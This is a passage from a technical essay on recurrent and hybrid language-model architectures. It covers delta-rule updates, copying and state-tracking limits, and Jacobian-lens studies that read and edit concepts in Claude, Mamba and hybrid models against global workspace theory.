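In the earlier example, a token adds 10 with the pattern (0.6, 0.8) to the state (5, 3). The state already gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4 under that pattern, so with β = 1 the layer adds only 10 − 5.4 = 4.6 times the pattern.

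| Rule | New state | Read with (0.6, 0.8) | Read with (1, 0) | Read with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | (5, 3) | 5.4 | 5 | 3 |
| Plain addition | (11, 11) | 15.4 | 11 | 11 |
| Delta rule, β = 0.5 | (6.38, 4.84) | 7.7 | 6.38 | 4.84 |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | (7.76, 6.68) | 10 | 7.76 | 6.68 |

With β = 1, a later token can recover the new value exactly. The older values are still distorted because the keys overlap, but less than under plain addition. If the state had already returned 10 for this key, the layer would have changed nothing, so repeating a fact does not increase the stored value.

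A DeltaNet layer's write therefore depends on what the layer already holds, unlike a Mamba layer's. But the key, the value and β all come from the current input, so the old content affects the size of the correction and not whether it happens. With β = 1, the new value always replaces whatever was stored under its key.

Gated DeltaNet also multiplies the whole state by a retention factor, as Mamba-2 does. Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate factor for each number in the key. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that both now serve as the recurrent layers in several large language models.

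### Copying and recall

A fixed-size state's limits are easiest to prove for copying. Suppose a model reads a random string of L tokens from an alphabet of D tokens and must then repeat it. There are Dᴸ possible strings. If the state has S possible settings, the model can produce at most S different answers, so it copies at most a fraction S/Dᴸ of the strings correctly. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved this for any model with a fixed-size memory in *Repeat After Me* (2024), and showed that a two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length is exponential in its number of heads.

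The limit is high for models of a realistic size. At 16 bits per number, Mamba-1 2.8B's state can hold about 84 million bits, or 5.4 million tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. In practice, models fail on much shorter inputs. Jelassi and colleagues trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy up to 300 random letters, or only about 1,400 bits. The transformers needed a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy on whole strings fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings exceeded that length, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually.

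The transformers had learned to match the last few letters they wrote against the original string and copy the letter that came next. This works because the whole string is still in the cache. A recurrent layer has to store every letter in recoverable form before it is clear which one will be needed. Jelassi and colleagues also gave trained models a phone book and asked for one number. Pythia did much better than Mamba models of similar size, even though the Mamba models were better at predicting ordinary text.

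Newer recurrent layers have narrowed the gap on some tasks. The table gives results from Lahoti and colleagues for models with 1.5 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in texts of about 2,000 tokens.

| Test (% correct) | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract facts from web pages (SWDE) | 48.9 | 30.7 | 28.5 | 32.7 |
| Extract facts from documents (FDA) | 58.4 | 23.7 | 23.4 | 28.3 |
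| Answer questions on a passage (SQuAD) | 46.6 | 39.1 | 40.1 | 40.0 |
| Find a hidden item in 2,048 tokens | 100.0 | 53.8 | 95.4 | 93.8 |
| Find a hidden item in 4,096 tokens | 0.0 | 11.8 | 50.6 | 49.8 |

Lahoti and colleagues think the transformer's zero in the last row may be due to how it encodes positions, so the zero is not evidence about memory. Mamba-3 is far better than Mamba-2 at finding a single hidden item, which stands out from the surrounding text. It is no better at extracting facts from web pages and documents, where the question could be about any of many similar details.

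The transformer does not always score higher on recall. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) lists scores for an earlier set of models with 1.3 billion parameters. The transformer scored 66.6 to Mamba's 41.4 on SWDE, but Mamba scored 35.2 to the transformer's 31.5 on SQuAD. Still, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) treats weak recall as a drawback of a bounded state, and Lahoti and colleagues expect most recurrent layers to end up in hybrids, where attention layers compensate for the weak recall.

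### Order and rereading

A recurrent model has to select what to store as it reads, so the order of its input matters. Suppose a prompt contains 1,000 names with seven-digit phone numbers and a question about one person's number. If the question comes last, the state has to hold all the names and numbers, and the numbers alone take about 23,000 bits. If it comes first, the state only has to hold one name until the matching entry arrives, and then one number of about 23 bits.

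To benefit, the model has to use the question to select what it writes. A Mamba layer can't use its own state for this, but a stack of layers can. A lower layer keeps the name in its state and reads it into the residual stream at each position. When the matching entry arrives, a higher layer can use that information to set a large Δ and write the number strongly. The model then selects based on what it already holds, as the theory requires, but this takes at least two layers and two states.

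A user can get the same advantage without rearranging the prompt by including it twice. *Just read twice* (2024) proposes this as a way to close the recall gap in recurrent language models. On the second pass, the state already holds the question, so the model can store details that it dropped the first time. A decoder can also use the question when it processes the second copy, but its cache still holds the first copy, so it has no dropped details to recover. Rereading does not enlarge the recurrent model's state, so it can't help much with a task such as copying out the whole phone book.

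### Tracking a changing situation

These models fail at some tasks that need very little memory. Suppose five balls, A to E, sit in five places, and a text describes a series of swaps. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so seven bits are enough to record the current one. But the order of the swaps matters. Swapping places 1 and 3 and then places 3 and 5 turns ABCDE into CBEDA, while the reverse order gives EBADC.

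Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, argue that S4 and Mamba cannot solve this problem for texts of every length, however they are trained. Mamba's transition matrices are diagonal, so the numbers in its state do not mix. The long products of these matrices that carry old inputs forward therefore reduce to products of ordinary numbers, and a computer can compute all of them in a fixed number of parallel steps.

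Merrill and colleagues prove that the whole model falls within TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size whose gates switch on when enough of their inputs are on. Tracking the balls is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, which most researchers believe is larger than TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fixed number of Mamba layers is enough. The proof lets the model's numbers become more precise as the text grows, so the limit does not come from rounding. The same argument covers following chess moves written as pairs of squares, and similar examples include running a program or keeping track of who has which coin in a story.

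In their experiments, a one-layer recurrent network learned to combine sequences of rearrangements of five objects at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, although S4 and Mamba often needed fewer than the transformer. All three also needed extra layers for an easier task that a fixed-depth circuit can solve, so part of the difficulty comes from learning rather than from the limit the theorem proves.

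Transformers have the same limit, so the argument removes a supposed advantage of state-space models without giving decoders one. It also applies to a single pass through the text, whereas a model that writes down the arrangement after every swap only has to carry out one swap at a time. Global workspace theory doesn't require unlimited accuracy either, since people also lose track of shuffled objects. But the argument does weaken the idea that a state counts as a record of the current situation simply because it persists.

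### Negative factors, rotations and swaps

The simplest changing situation to track is a light switch. Each 1 in a sequence flips the switch and each 0 leaves it alone, so the model has to say whether the number of 1s is odd, a task known as parity. A running count would work until it became too large for the model's numbers to represent exactly. Mamba's retention factors are all positive, and Grazzi and colleagues show that this prevents the state from alternating with each flip. When the input is a long row of 1s, repeated multiplication by a positive number moves the state steadily towards a limit or off to infinity.

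A layer with a negative retention factor can track whether it has read an odd or even number of 1s. Suppose it multiplies the state by −1 and then adds 1 whenever it reads a 1, and leaves the state alone when it reads a 0. Starting from 0, a row of 1s gives 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. Grazzi and colleagues made negative factors possible by replacing each retention factor r with 2r − 1, which widens the range from 0–1 to between −1 and 1 without adding computation.

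A change of sign isn't enough to count in threes, because a real number repeatedly multiplied by the same real factor can alternate between two values but can't cycle through three. Rotating the state by 120 degrees at each step works, since it returns to the start after three steps. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) extends this to cycles of any length k by multiplying the state by a complex number that rotates it one k-th of a circle. Mamba-3 uses rotations of this kind.

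The table shows scores on parity and modular addition, where 0 is chance level and 100 is perfect. The models were trained on short sequences and tested on longer ones.

| Model | Parity | Clock sums | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.0 | 9.5 | Grazzi and colleagues |
| Mamba with negative factors | 100.0 | 24.1 | Grazzi and colleagues |
| DeltaNet | 1.7 | 31.4 | Grazzi and colleagues |
| DeltaNet with negative factors | 100.0 | 97.1 | Grazzi and colleagues |
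| Mamba-2 | 0.9 | 47.8 | Lahoti and colleagues |
| Mamba-3 without rotations | 2.3 | 1.5 | Lahoti and colleagues |
| Mamba-3 | 100.0 | 98.5 | Lahoti and colleagues |

Neither change lets a diagonal layer track the balls. Turning by 30 degrees and then 50 has the same effect as turning by 50 and then 30, but the order of swaps matters. *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) notes that the limit Merrill and colleagues found applies to diagonal layers with complex as well as real numbers. Extra depth recovers only part of what diagonal layers lose, according to *Yggdrasil* (2026).

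The delta rule does better because it can mix the numbers in a state. Suppose the state is again (5, 3), with the key (0.71, −0.71) and the value 0. With β = 1, the update gives (4, 4), which erases the difference between the two numbers. With β = 2, it swaps them, giving (3, 5). The original DeltaNet limits β to 1, so a layer can only merge or erase contents. Raising the limit to 2 lets the layer swap them too.

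Grazzi and colleagues confirmed this on five objects. When every token described a single swap, one DeltaNet layer with the wider range learned the task, while five layers with the original range barely handled sequences longer than those in training. Mamba did poorly with either range. When one token could describe any rearrangement of the five objects, every model failed before the sequences reached 30 tokens. A rearrangement of five objects can take up to four swaps, but a DeltaNet layer updates its state only once per token. Spreading each rearrangement over four tokens let the five-layer DeltaNet track about 50 rearrangements in a row.

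*DeltaProduct* (2025) instead gives the layer several delta-rule updates per token, which takes more computation. Siems and colleagues get a similar effect from a single update by letting Kimi Delta Attention's factors be negative as well. They prove that one such layer can track the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps, and that three layers can track any finite set of reversible changes. With this change, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters ran at 96–97% of its original speed and performed similarly on ordinary text.

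These repairs counter the claim that a recurrent layer must give up either fast training or state tracking, but they do not show that a trained model will track situations reliably. A swap or rotation that preserves everything in the state also preserves any error in it, and Siems and colleagues cite recent work in which small errors build up over long sequences. Older recurrent networks can correct such errors by pushing each number in the state back towards a few allowed values at every step. *M²RNN* (2026) returns to non-linear updates of this general kind, with a larger state.

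The benefit for everyday language also seems modest. In Grazzi and colleagues' tests, DeltaNet with the wider range predicted code and mathematics better but general validation text slightly worse. Lahoti and colleagues note that complex numbers have generally not helped language models, and they added them to Mamba-3 specifically for state tracking.

### Fading is not competition

A recurrent state resembles a workspace in that new content displaces old content. In global workspace theory, though, contents compete to enter, and existing content can keep new content out, as when the image seen by one eye keeps the other eye's image out of awareness.

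Contents do not compete in this way inside a Mamba layer. The amount each new word adds to the state does not depend on how strong the existing contents are, and two incompatible contents can both remain at reduced strength. A Mamba-2 head applies a single retention factor to its whole state, so a content can fade merely because an unrelated word arrived. The delta rule is more precise, since it mainly removes what the layer stored under the same or a similar key. But it always favors the newer content over the older, and contents stored under keys that do not overlap never compete.

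A stack of layers could still learn to make pieces of information compete. For example, a lower layer could hold the topic of a conversation, and higher layers could use it to filter out words that don't fit. But the design doesn't guarantee this, and one layer may drop information that another keeps.

Wang and Reid also found little sign that information enters the state suddenly. They measured the width of the transition as the model came to represent a country's name, with a larger width meaning a more gradual change. The widths were 0.98 and 0.92 in the states of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, but only 0.30 and 0.23 in their residual streams. In these two models, the abrupt change that global workspace theory calls ignition seems to happen more in the residual stream at a single position than in the state, which persists across positions.

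## Measured workspace properties in decoders and state-space models

Wang and Reid measured those widths with the Jacobian lens, which turns a vector inside a model into a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues developed the lens for Anthropic's Claude models, which are causal decoders, and Wang and Reid extended it in September 2026 to the recurrent states of three Mamba models. The two studies allow a rough comparison of where the two designs hold content and what that content can affect.

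### How the lens turns a vector into words

A small change to the vector at one position spreads through the remaining layers and shifts the final vectors at that position and at later ones. For very small changes, each shift is proportional to the change, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian gives the proportions. Gurnee and colleagues computed these matrices on 1,000 texts and averaged them for each layer ℓ:

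Jℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all texts and all positions t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the vector at layer ℓ and position t. To read a vector h, they multiply it by Jℓ and treat the result as if it had come from the last layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jℓ h))

W is the model's output matrix, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that h tends to make the model output, now or later.

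Averaging over many texts should largely cancel effects that depend on a particular text. A representation of a spider might make "eight" more likely in a question about legs and "web" more likely in a story. The main effect left after averaging should be to make "spider" more likely in general.

Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. The J-space contains the vectors formed by adding a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in a layer's vectors. Its contents are readable from a little over a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end.

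Gurnee and colleagues also used the directions to change what a model computes. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When they swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", it answered 6. For 90 such questions, they built a representation of the unstated concept without the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part produced the answer for the new concept 61% of the time, although that part held only 10–15% of the variation. Swapping the outside part worked 28% of the time, and only 6% when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

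Several operations can also use the same content. After the direction for "China" replaced the one for "France", Claude answered three different prompts with China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such operations, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, whose directions were only weakly present before the swap.

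### What one position holds in Claude

To estimate the capacity of the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude lists of 80 words and applied the lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any of the workspace layers. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read were present at each comma, and this number stayed about the same as the list went on. Only one or two were present in any single layer.

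Lists of related words gave a different result. After Claude had read a few animals, nearly all 80 on the list were present in the J-space, including those it had not yet read. The J-space apparently held the category, which the lens could show only as many individual animals. When the list switched to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals. Within a category, words stayed readable through the lens long after Claude had read them, so the change of topic rather than the passage of time cleared them.

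This looks more like competition than the fading in a Mamba-2 head does. In their commentary, Dehaene and colleagues take the results as evidence of a few coherent ideas that change abruptly with the topic, and suggest that the J-space may be best understood as a single state of mind. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long are more cautious in their essay for the same collection. They point out that the number of active word directions may not match the number of concepts, because the lens misses concepts that have no single-token name.

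A position holds six words across its layers but only one or two in each layer, which also complicates the idea of a single content per position. The words in different layers can be successive steps of one process. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, each at a later layer of the same position. Claude could also hold two concepts at one position when told to think about both, but it had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept. People show similar interference, though Dehaene and colleagues describe the effect in Claude as moderate.

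Entry into the J-space is fairly abrupt. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors for two countries at the blank in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and varied the mixture in small steps. In early layers, the vector at that position moved gradually from one country to the other. From the layer where the J-space became readable, it stayed close to one country until the mixture reached a threshold, then switched to the other.

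### How content moves between Claude's positions

The limited J-spaces at individual positions would form a single workspace for the whole text only if attention or the words the model writes connected those positions.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for attention heads that relay J-space content. They scored each head in the workspace layers on how strongly its weights amplify the word directions and how faithfully they copy each one, and selected the top 1%. They switched these heads off and checked how many of the lens's 25 top words remained at each position. In the most affected layers, 67% of the words remained, compared with 86% when they switched off the same number of random heads in the same layers. Claude's most likely next word changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads, so the selected heads had more effect on the J-space than on the output.

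The relay heads mattered much more when Claude had to report something from an earlier position. The researchers told Claude that a thought might have been implanted in its activity. They added a word's direction, such as "lightning", at every position of the user's message, and started Claude's answer with a claim to have detected a thought. When they added the direction at the best strength, Claude named the right word in 54% of trials. The rate fell to 9% without the relay heads and rose slightly without the random heads.

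This is the kind of evidence needed to defend the idea of one moving workspace, because changing some positions altered what Claude did at a later one. But Claude said "lightning" only where its answer called for the name of the thought. The later position could have retrieved the word from the key-value cache at that point, without any position in between having held it. Gurnee and colleagues describe the workspace as belonging to one position. They expect its contents to change more abruptly from token to token than the contents of a person's workspace do over time, since attention can always retrieve earlier results.

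The relay heads also explain only part of the lens contents. About two-thirds survived without them even in the most affected layers, so each position must compute much of its content locally or receive it through other heads. Butlin and his co-authors find the evidence for a shared mechanism inconclusive because the heads' scores are averages. The same scores could arise if different heads relayed different parts of the J-space, or if they copied all of it only roughly.

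Two further results suggest some continuity. In the middle layers, nearby positions shared the lens's top word more often than chance would predict. Dehaene and colleagues also describe a preliminary test in which the first word of a sequence determined the last. For example, a sequence that started with "violin" always ended with "river", however many words came between them. Removing the J-space impaired Claude's predictions across long gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. The J-space therefore seems to help connect distant words, though Claude may need it only to retrieve "violin" at the end, not to hold it throughout.

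### Fitting the lens to a recurrent state

In a state-space model, researchers can also examine the recurrent state. Wang and Reid computed the average derivative of the final-layer vectors with respect to each layer's recurrent state, using 1,000 texts of up to 128 tokens. The state after a token can affect the final vectors through the layer's output at that token and through later states. Their main lens includes both routes, and a control version includes only the output at that token.

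For one layer of Mamba-2, the resulting map uses about 1.7 billion numbers to convert a state of 655,360 numbers into a vector of 2,560. The map's size alone probably doesn't explain the concepts it finds, because Wang and Reid did not train it to recognise concepts. When they shuffled the numbers in the state before applying the lens, its recovery score on multi-step questions also fell from 0.557 to 0.021.

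That score measures how well a lens finds a concept that the model should have computed but that is not the answer. It depends on the concept's best rank at any layer. A concept that always ranks first scores 1, one that always ranks tenth scores about 0.5, and one that never ranks in the top 100 scores 0. The joint reading scales the outputs of the residual and state lenses to the same length and adds them. The last column shows the decoder Pythia for comparison.

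| Task | Mamba-2 residual stream | Mamba-2 state | Mamba-2 joint | Pythia residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.470 |
| Several languages | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.324 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.736 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.063 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.008 |
| Correcting a typo | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.377 |

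In Mamba-2, the state lens outscores the residual lens on all six tasks, and the joint reading outscores both on five. The size of the gain on multi-step questions suggests that the state and the residual stream reveal partly different content. Adding a shuffled state to the residual reading lowered the score to 0.431, so combining any two vectors is not enough to produce the gain. A joint reading without the scaling beat the residual lens on all six tasks in Mamba-1 and on five in both versions of Mamba-3.

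On multi-step questions, language tasks and arithmetic, the layer where content was easiest to read came earlier in the state than in the residual stream. This is consistent with content flowing from the state into the stream, but Wang and Reid did not establish that it did. For typo correction, the order was often reversed.

### Seattle, May and lists of words

Wang and Reid tracked the concept "Seattle" through a prompt that asks what lies across the northern border of the Space Needle's home state. Mamba-2 correctly answers Canada. The prompt never mentions Seattle, but both lenses show the city by the end of "Needle". In the state of layer 28, "Seattle" then ranks first at every remaining token. In the residual stream, it drops out of the top 100 at every layer over the tokens "its northern border", then returns to first place at the last token.

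If the model's state carries information forward for later use, we would expect some content to remain there after disappearing from the stream, as "Seattle" did. However, Wang and Reid did not test whether "Seattle" would still return to the stream if it were removed from the state. The answer also depends more directly on Washington State than on the city, so "Seattle" may have persisted without contributing much to the answer.

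In a question about the month of the emerald birthstone, by contrast, "May" became readable in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but never entered the top 100 in any layer's state. Mamba-2 still gave the correct month number, 5. Wang and Reid chose both prompts as illustrations and do not report how often each pattern occurs.

In their word-list test, each model read 80 words, and over the last 20 the researchers counted how many earlier words ranked in the lens's top five at any layer. On average, the states of Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 held 7.5, 6.7 and 5.9 words, compared with 2.1 in Pythia's residual stream. The Mambas' residual streams held at most about one word each, so the lens could read nearly all of these words only in the state.

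These totals combine many separate states. One layer can contribute at most five words, and different layers often contribute different ones. Mamba-1's count rose from 0.3 when Wang and Reid sampled only some of its layers to 7.5 when they read all 63 that have a state lens. A higher count is therefore evidence of more readable memory, but not of a single store that holds several words together.

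The comparison with Pythia is also less direct than it looks, because Wang and Reid read only Pythia's residual stream, not its key-value cache. The figure of 2.1 words counts only those Pythia had brought into the stream at a given comma, not all those it could retrieve. The lens for Pythia also covers only 31 layers, which gives words fewer chances to appear, although Mamba-3 reached 5.9 words with just 23 layers.

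The count may include words that the model did not remember individually. The example list Wang and Reid print has 20 countries, 20 first names, 20 surnames and 20 cities. If a category brings its members into the lens, as it did in Claude, some city names could appear because the list contains other cities. The count also can't be compared with the six words in Claude, because Gurnee and colleagues used unrelated words and a limit of 25 instead of five.

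### Reports of injected words and sudden transitions

Wang and Reid repeated the implanted-thought test, injecting a word into either the residual stream or the state. They supplied the answer up to where the model had to name the word, and counted a trial as a success if the injected word was the model's top prediction. The table shows these results with the word counts and the transition widths (smaller means more sudden). Nemotron-3.5 is a 30-billion-parameter hybrid from NVIDIA.

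| Model | Place | Earlier words held | Injected words reported | Transition width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | residual stream | 2.1 | 2 of 99 | 0.41 |
| Mamba-1 | residual stream | 0.8 | 0 of 99 | 0.30 |
| Mamba-1 | state | 7.5 | 0 of 99 | 0.98 |
| Mamba-2 | residual stream | 0.5 | 0 of 99 | 0.23 |
| Mamba-2 | state | 6.7 | 4 of 99 | 0.92 |
| Mamba-3 | residual stream | 1.0 | 6 of 101 | 0.94 |
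| Mamba-3 | state | 5.9 | 49 of 101 | 0.95 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | residual stream | 1.6 | 0 of 99 | 0.37 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | state | 3.1 | 93 of 99 | 0.85 |

In Mamba-3 and Nemotron, a word injected into the state while the model reads the question can reach the answer. The word "lightning" ranked 18,967th in Mamba-3 and 25,338th in Nemotron without the injection, and first in both with it. The supplied answer already includes the claim that the model has detected a thought, so the test does not show that the model would notice one unprompted.

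Persistence alone does not explain these successes. Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 also carry their states forward, and more of the earlier words were readable in those states, yet the models almost never reported an injected word. A state can evidently hold readable content for many tokens without making it available for this kind of report. This counts against using the number of words a state holds to measure how well it works as a workspace.

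The transition widths do not fit a simple division of labour either. Nemotron shows the same contrast between stream and state as Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. In Mamba-3 the transition is gradual in both, although Mamba-3 reports injected words far better than the two older Mambas. Mamba-3 therefore does not seem to need a sudden transition like the one Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude to report a word from its state.

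Wang and Reid also tested whether instructions affect what the lens detects. When Qwen3.6-27B was told to think about a concept, the concept appeared in the top five 38% of the time, compared with 7% in a control condition. The instruction made no such difference in the Mambas' states, where the rates with and without it were 15% and 15% in Mamba-1, 15% and 20% in Mamba-2, and 7% and 9% in Mamba-3. This may reflect the models' limited ability to follow instructions more than their design, because Pythia did no better (4% and 7%). Gurnee and colleagues found that this kind of control tends to improve with model size.

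In another test, the state's contents seemed to depend less on the task than the residual stream's did. The name of a text's language appeared in the Mambas' residual streams more often when the task explicitly called for it than when the model could use it automatically, and the rates differed by 0.88 to 1.00. In their states, the rates differed by only 0 to 0.375. Whether the language was present in the state in both cases or absent in both cannot be determined from these differences alone.

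### One carrier or two

Readable content in the state might have no effect on the output, so Wang and Reid tried to change answers by editing it. The simplest edit removes as much of the old concept's direction a as the vector x contains and adds the same amount of the new concept's direction b:

new x = x + (x·a)(b − a)

If x·a is −2, however, the edit adds −2(b − a), which moves the vector away from the new concept. Their sign-guarded edit uses the size of x·a and ignores its sign:

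new x = x + |x·a|(b − a)

They applied both edits to prompts that asked for a member of a category, such as a country. For Mamba-2, changing only the state brought the new word into the top five in 0 of 335 trials with the simple edit and in 258 with the guarded edit. The rates were 290 of 446 for Mamba-1 and 662 of 728 for Mamba-3, and random edits of the same size almost never worked. Content in the state can therefore affect the output of all three models, and the failure of one edit is weak evidence that it cannot.

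A concept should also be available for reasoning to count as workspace content. Wang and Reid tested this with 90 two-step questions, in which replacing the unstated concept should change the answer. The table shows how many trials produced the right new answer. Without any edit, one trial in each Mamba model and none in Nemotron produced that answer.

| Model | Simple edit: stream / state / both | Guarded edit: stream / state / both |
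|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 10 / 1 / 11 | 5 / 1 / 4 |
| Mamba-2 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 12 / 2 / 6 |
| Mamba-3 | 3 / 12 / 14 | 0 / 16 / 0 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 31 / 0 / 31 | 16 / 5 / 1 |

With the guarded edit, changing only Mamba-3's state redirected 16 of 90 answers, while changing the state and the residual stream together redirected none. In 74 trials, the joint edit made the model name the new concept instead of answering the question, including 11 of the 16 trials that the state edit had redirected. For example, one edit replaced an elephant with a snake in a question about the animal's nose, which made "tongue" the correct answer. The model answered "tongue" after the state edit but "snake" after the joint edit.

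If the state and the stream worked as one store, one might expect the second edit to be redundant at worst. But the joint edit applies both changes at full strength, so it may push the model too hard towards saying the new word. The simple edit caused no such conflict in Mamba-3, where the joint version redirected 14 answers and the state version 12. Wang and Reid list several possible explanations without choosing between them.

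The edits also don show that the state and the residual stream have fixed roles. Reasoning responded mainly to state edits in Mamba-3, and mainly to residual stream edits in Nemotron and (with the guarded edit) Mamba-2. The stream also seems to matter more in Mamba-1, but the state edit there covered only 12 of the 33 layers in the range. Editing the state in all 33, with the control version of the lens, redirected seven answers.

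Wang and Reid also checked whether the state and the residual stream affect the final layer through the same directions. At each layer, they selected the 16 directions on which the two lenses agreed best. In Mamba-2, these accounted for 55% of the residual lens's total sensitivity and 66% of the state lens's, compared with less than 1% for random directions. Yet most of the concepts were readable from the other directions. On multi-step questions, the joint score was 0.679 with all the directions, 0.643 without those 16, and 0.233 with only those 16. The other directions may also contain shared content, so these scores do not show that either the state or the residual stream holds concepts the other lacks.

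A state-space model has at least two kinds of physical carrier, the state and the stream, and the lens can find a concept in one when it can't find it in the other. A single workspace could still extend over both if they acted together, but the experiments have not established that the state and the stream do so, or that the states of different layers do. The evidence for Claude has a similar gap, since it doesn't establish that different positions act together. Both studies provide stronger evidence for a privileged set of representations than for a unified stream.

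### Comparing the designs

The scores can't be used to rank the architectures, because the models differ in much more than architecture. Claude named injected words in 54% of trials and Pythia in 2%, although both are causal decoders. Edits also have little reasoning to redirect in a model that can't answer the two-step questions, and before any edit Pythia answered only 19 of the 90 correctly and Nemotron 49.

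Pythia and the first two Mambas make the fairest comparison, because they are nearly the same size and were trained on the same data. But the lens includes the Mambas' states and leaves out Pythia's cache. A lens for the cache's keys and values would make the comparison fairer, and might show many more earlier words in Pythia.

All the lenses can also show only single tokens. A model could hold "prompt injection" as one concept, but the lens can show it only as "prompt" and "injection", and it cannot show how separate concepts relate. If one design tends to store content in combinations that do not match single tokens, its scores will be too low. Neither study includes a text encoder, so these results provide no evidence on whether full attention makes the positions act more like one store.

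### Qwen3.6-27B as a transformer

Besides Pythia, Wang and Reid list a second transformer, Qwen3.6-27B. They took its figures from their earlier paper *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026), which uses the model as its standard example of a transformer whose layers each run once. But Qwen's model card describes 64 layers in 16 groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. Gated DeltaNet layers carry a recurrent state, so 48 of the 64 layers are recurrent.

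Qwen3.6-27B is a hybrid, like Nemotron, and Pythia is the only pure decoder in the comparison. Qwen has the most sudden transition, with a width of 0.10, but this can't be attributed to attention alone. The same is true of its success on 47 of the 90 two-step questions with the simple edit, compared with 9 for Pythia.

Qwen's low scores may also be misleading, because Wang and Reid read and edited only its residual stream. They report that Qwen held 0.7 earlier words and named none of 101 injected words. In Nemotron, the same injection into the residual stream also failed every time, but injection into the state succeeded in 93 of 99 trials. Qwen's 48 recurrent states could hold many more words than its residual stream does, but nobody has yet reported fitting a lens to them.

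## Hybrids, two-way recurrence and looped transformers

Qwen3.6-27B and Nemotron both combine attention with recurrence, so comparing them with Pythia or Mamba cannot show which of the two accounts for a result. Blocking attention and recurrence one at a time within the same model is more informative. Two other mixed designs help separate further factors. Two-way recurrent models keep fixed-size states but use text on both sides, as an encoder does. Looped transformers have recurrence over layers but not over text.

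### Hybrids in use in 2026

Most hybrids have three or four recurrent layers for every attention layer, although some run the two side by side.

| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 (Mamba-2) | 6 | 23 more layers contain only feed-forward networks |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 (Gated DeltaNet) | 8 | three recurrent, then one attention |
| Kimi K3 | 69 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 24 | three recurrent, then one attention, with an extra attention layer at the end |
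| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 36 (Mamba-2) | 36 | both in every block, side by side |

The Nemotron figures come from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). NVIDIA built Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the hybrid that Wang and Reid tested, from Nano's base version, according to its *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Larger Qwen3.5 models keep the same proportions, and the 397-billion-parameter version has 15 attention layers out of 60 (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, 2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the layer counts for Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists where the attention layers sit.

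At the cut after "The old man", a hybrid carries information forward in the fixed-size states of its recurrent layers and in the keys and values of its attention layers, which are stored in a cache that grows with the text. With the dimensions given in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the state of one Mamba-2 layer holds 256 × 64 × 128 numbers, or about 2.1 million. One attention layer adds 2 × 2 × 128 = 512 numbers per token, so it needs 4,096 tokens to store as much. If Ultra had Nano's ratio of 23 recurrent layers to 6 attention layers, the cache would match the combined recurrent state in size after about 16,000 tokens and be about 64 times larger after a million.

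The November 2026 update of Kimi K3 narrows the second route. Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3.1 Pro keeps the 69 recurrent layers, but in the other 24, each position can read at most 2,048 earlier positions, chosen by a learned component. Unchosen positions stay in the cache, so later positions can still read them. Each position gets its own selection, so the whole system does not share a single one.

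### Blocking one route at a time

The simplest test of a hybrid is to switch off its attention. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, did this in two sizes of RecurrentGemma and in Jamba-Mini-1.6. The models had to find a particular statement in up to 4,096 tokens of irrelevant text. All three scored 0%, even when attention stayed on until they began to answer. Repeating the text and the question, which can help purely recurrent models, made no difference.

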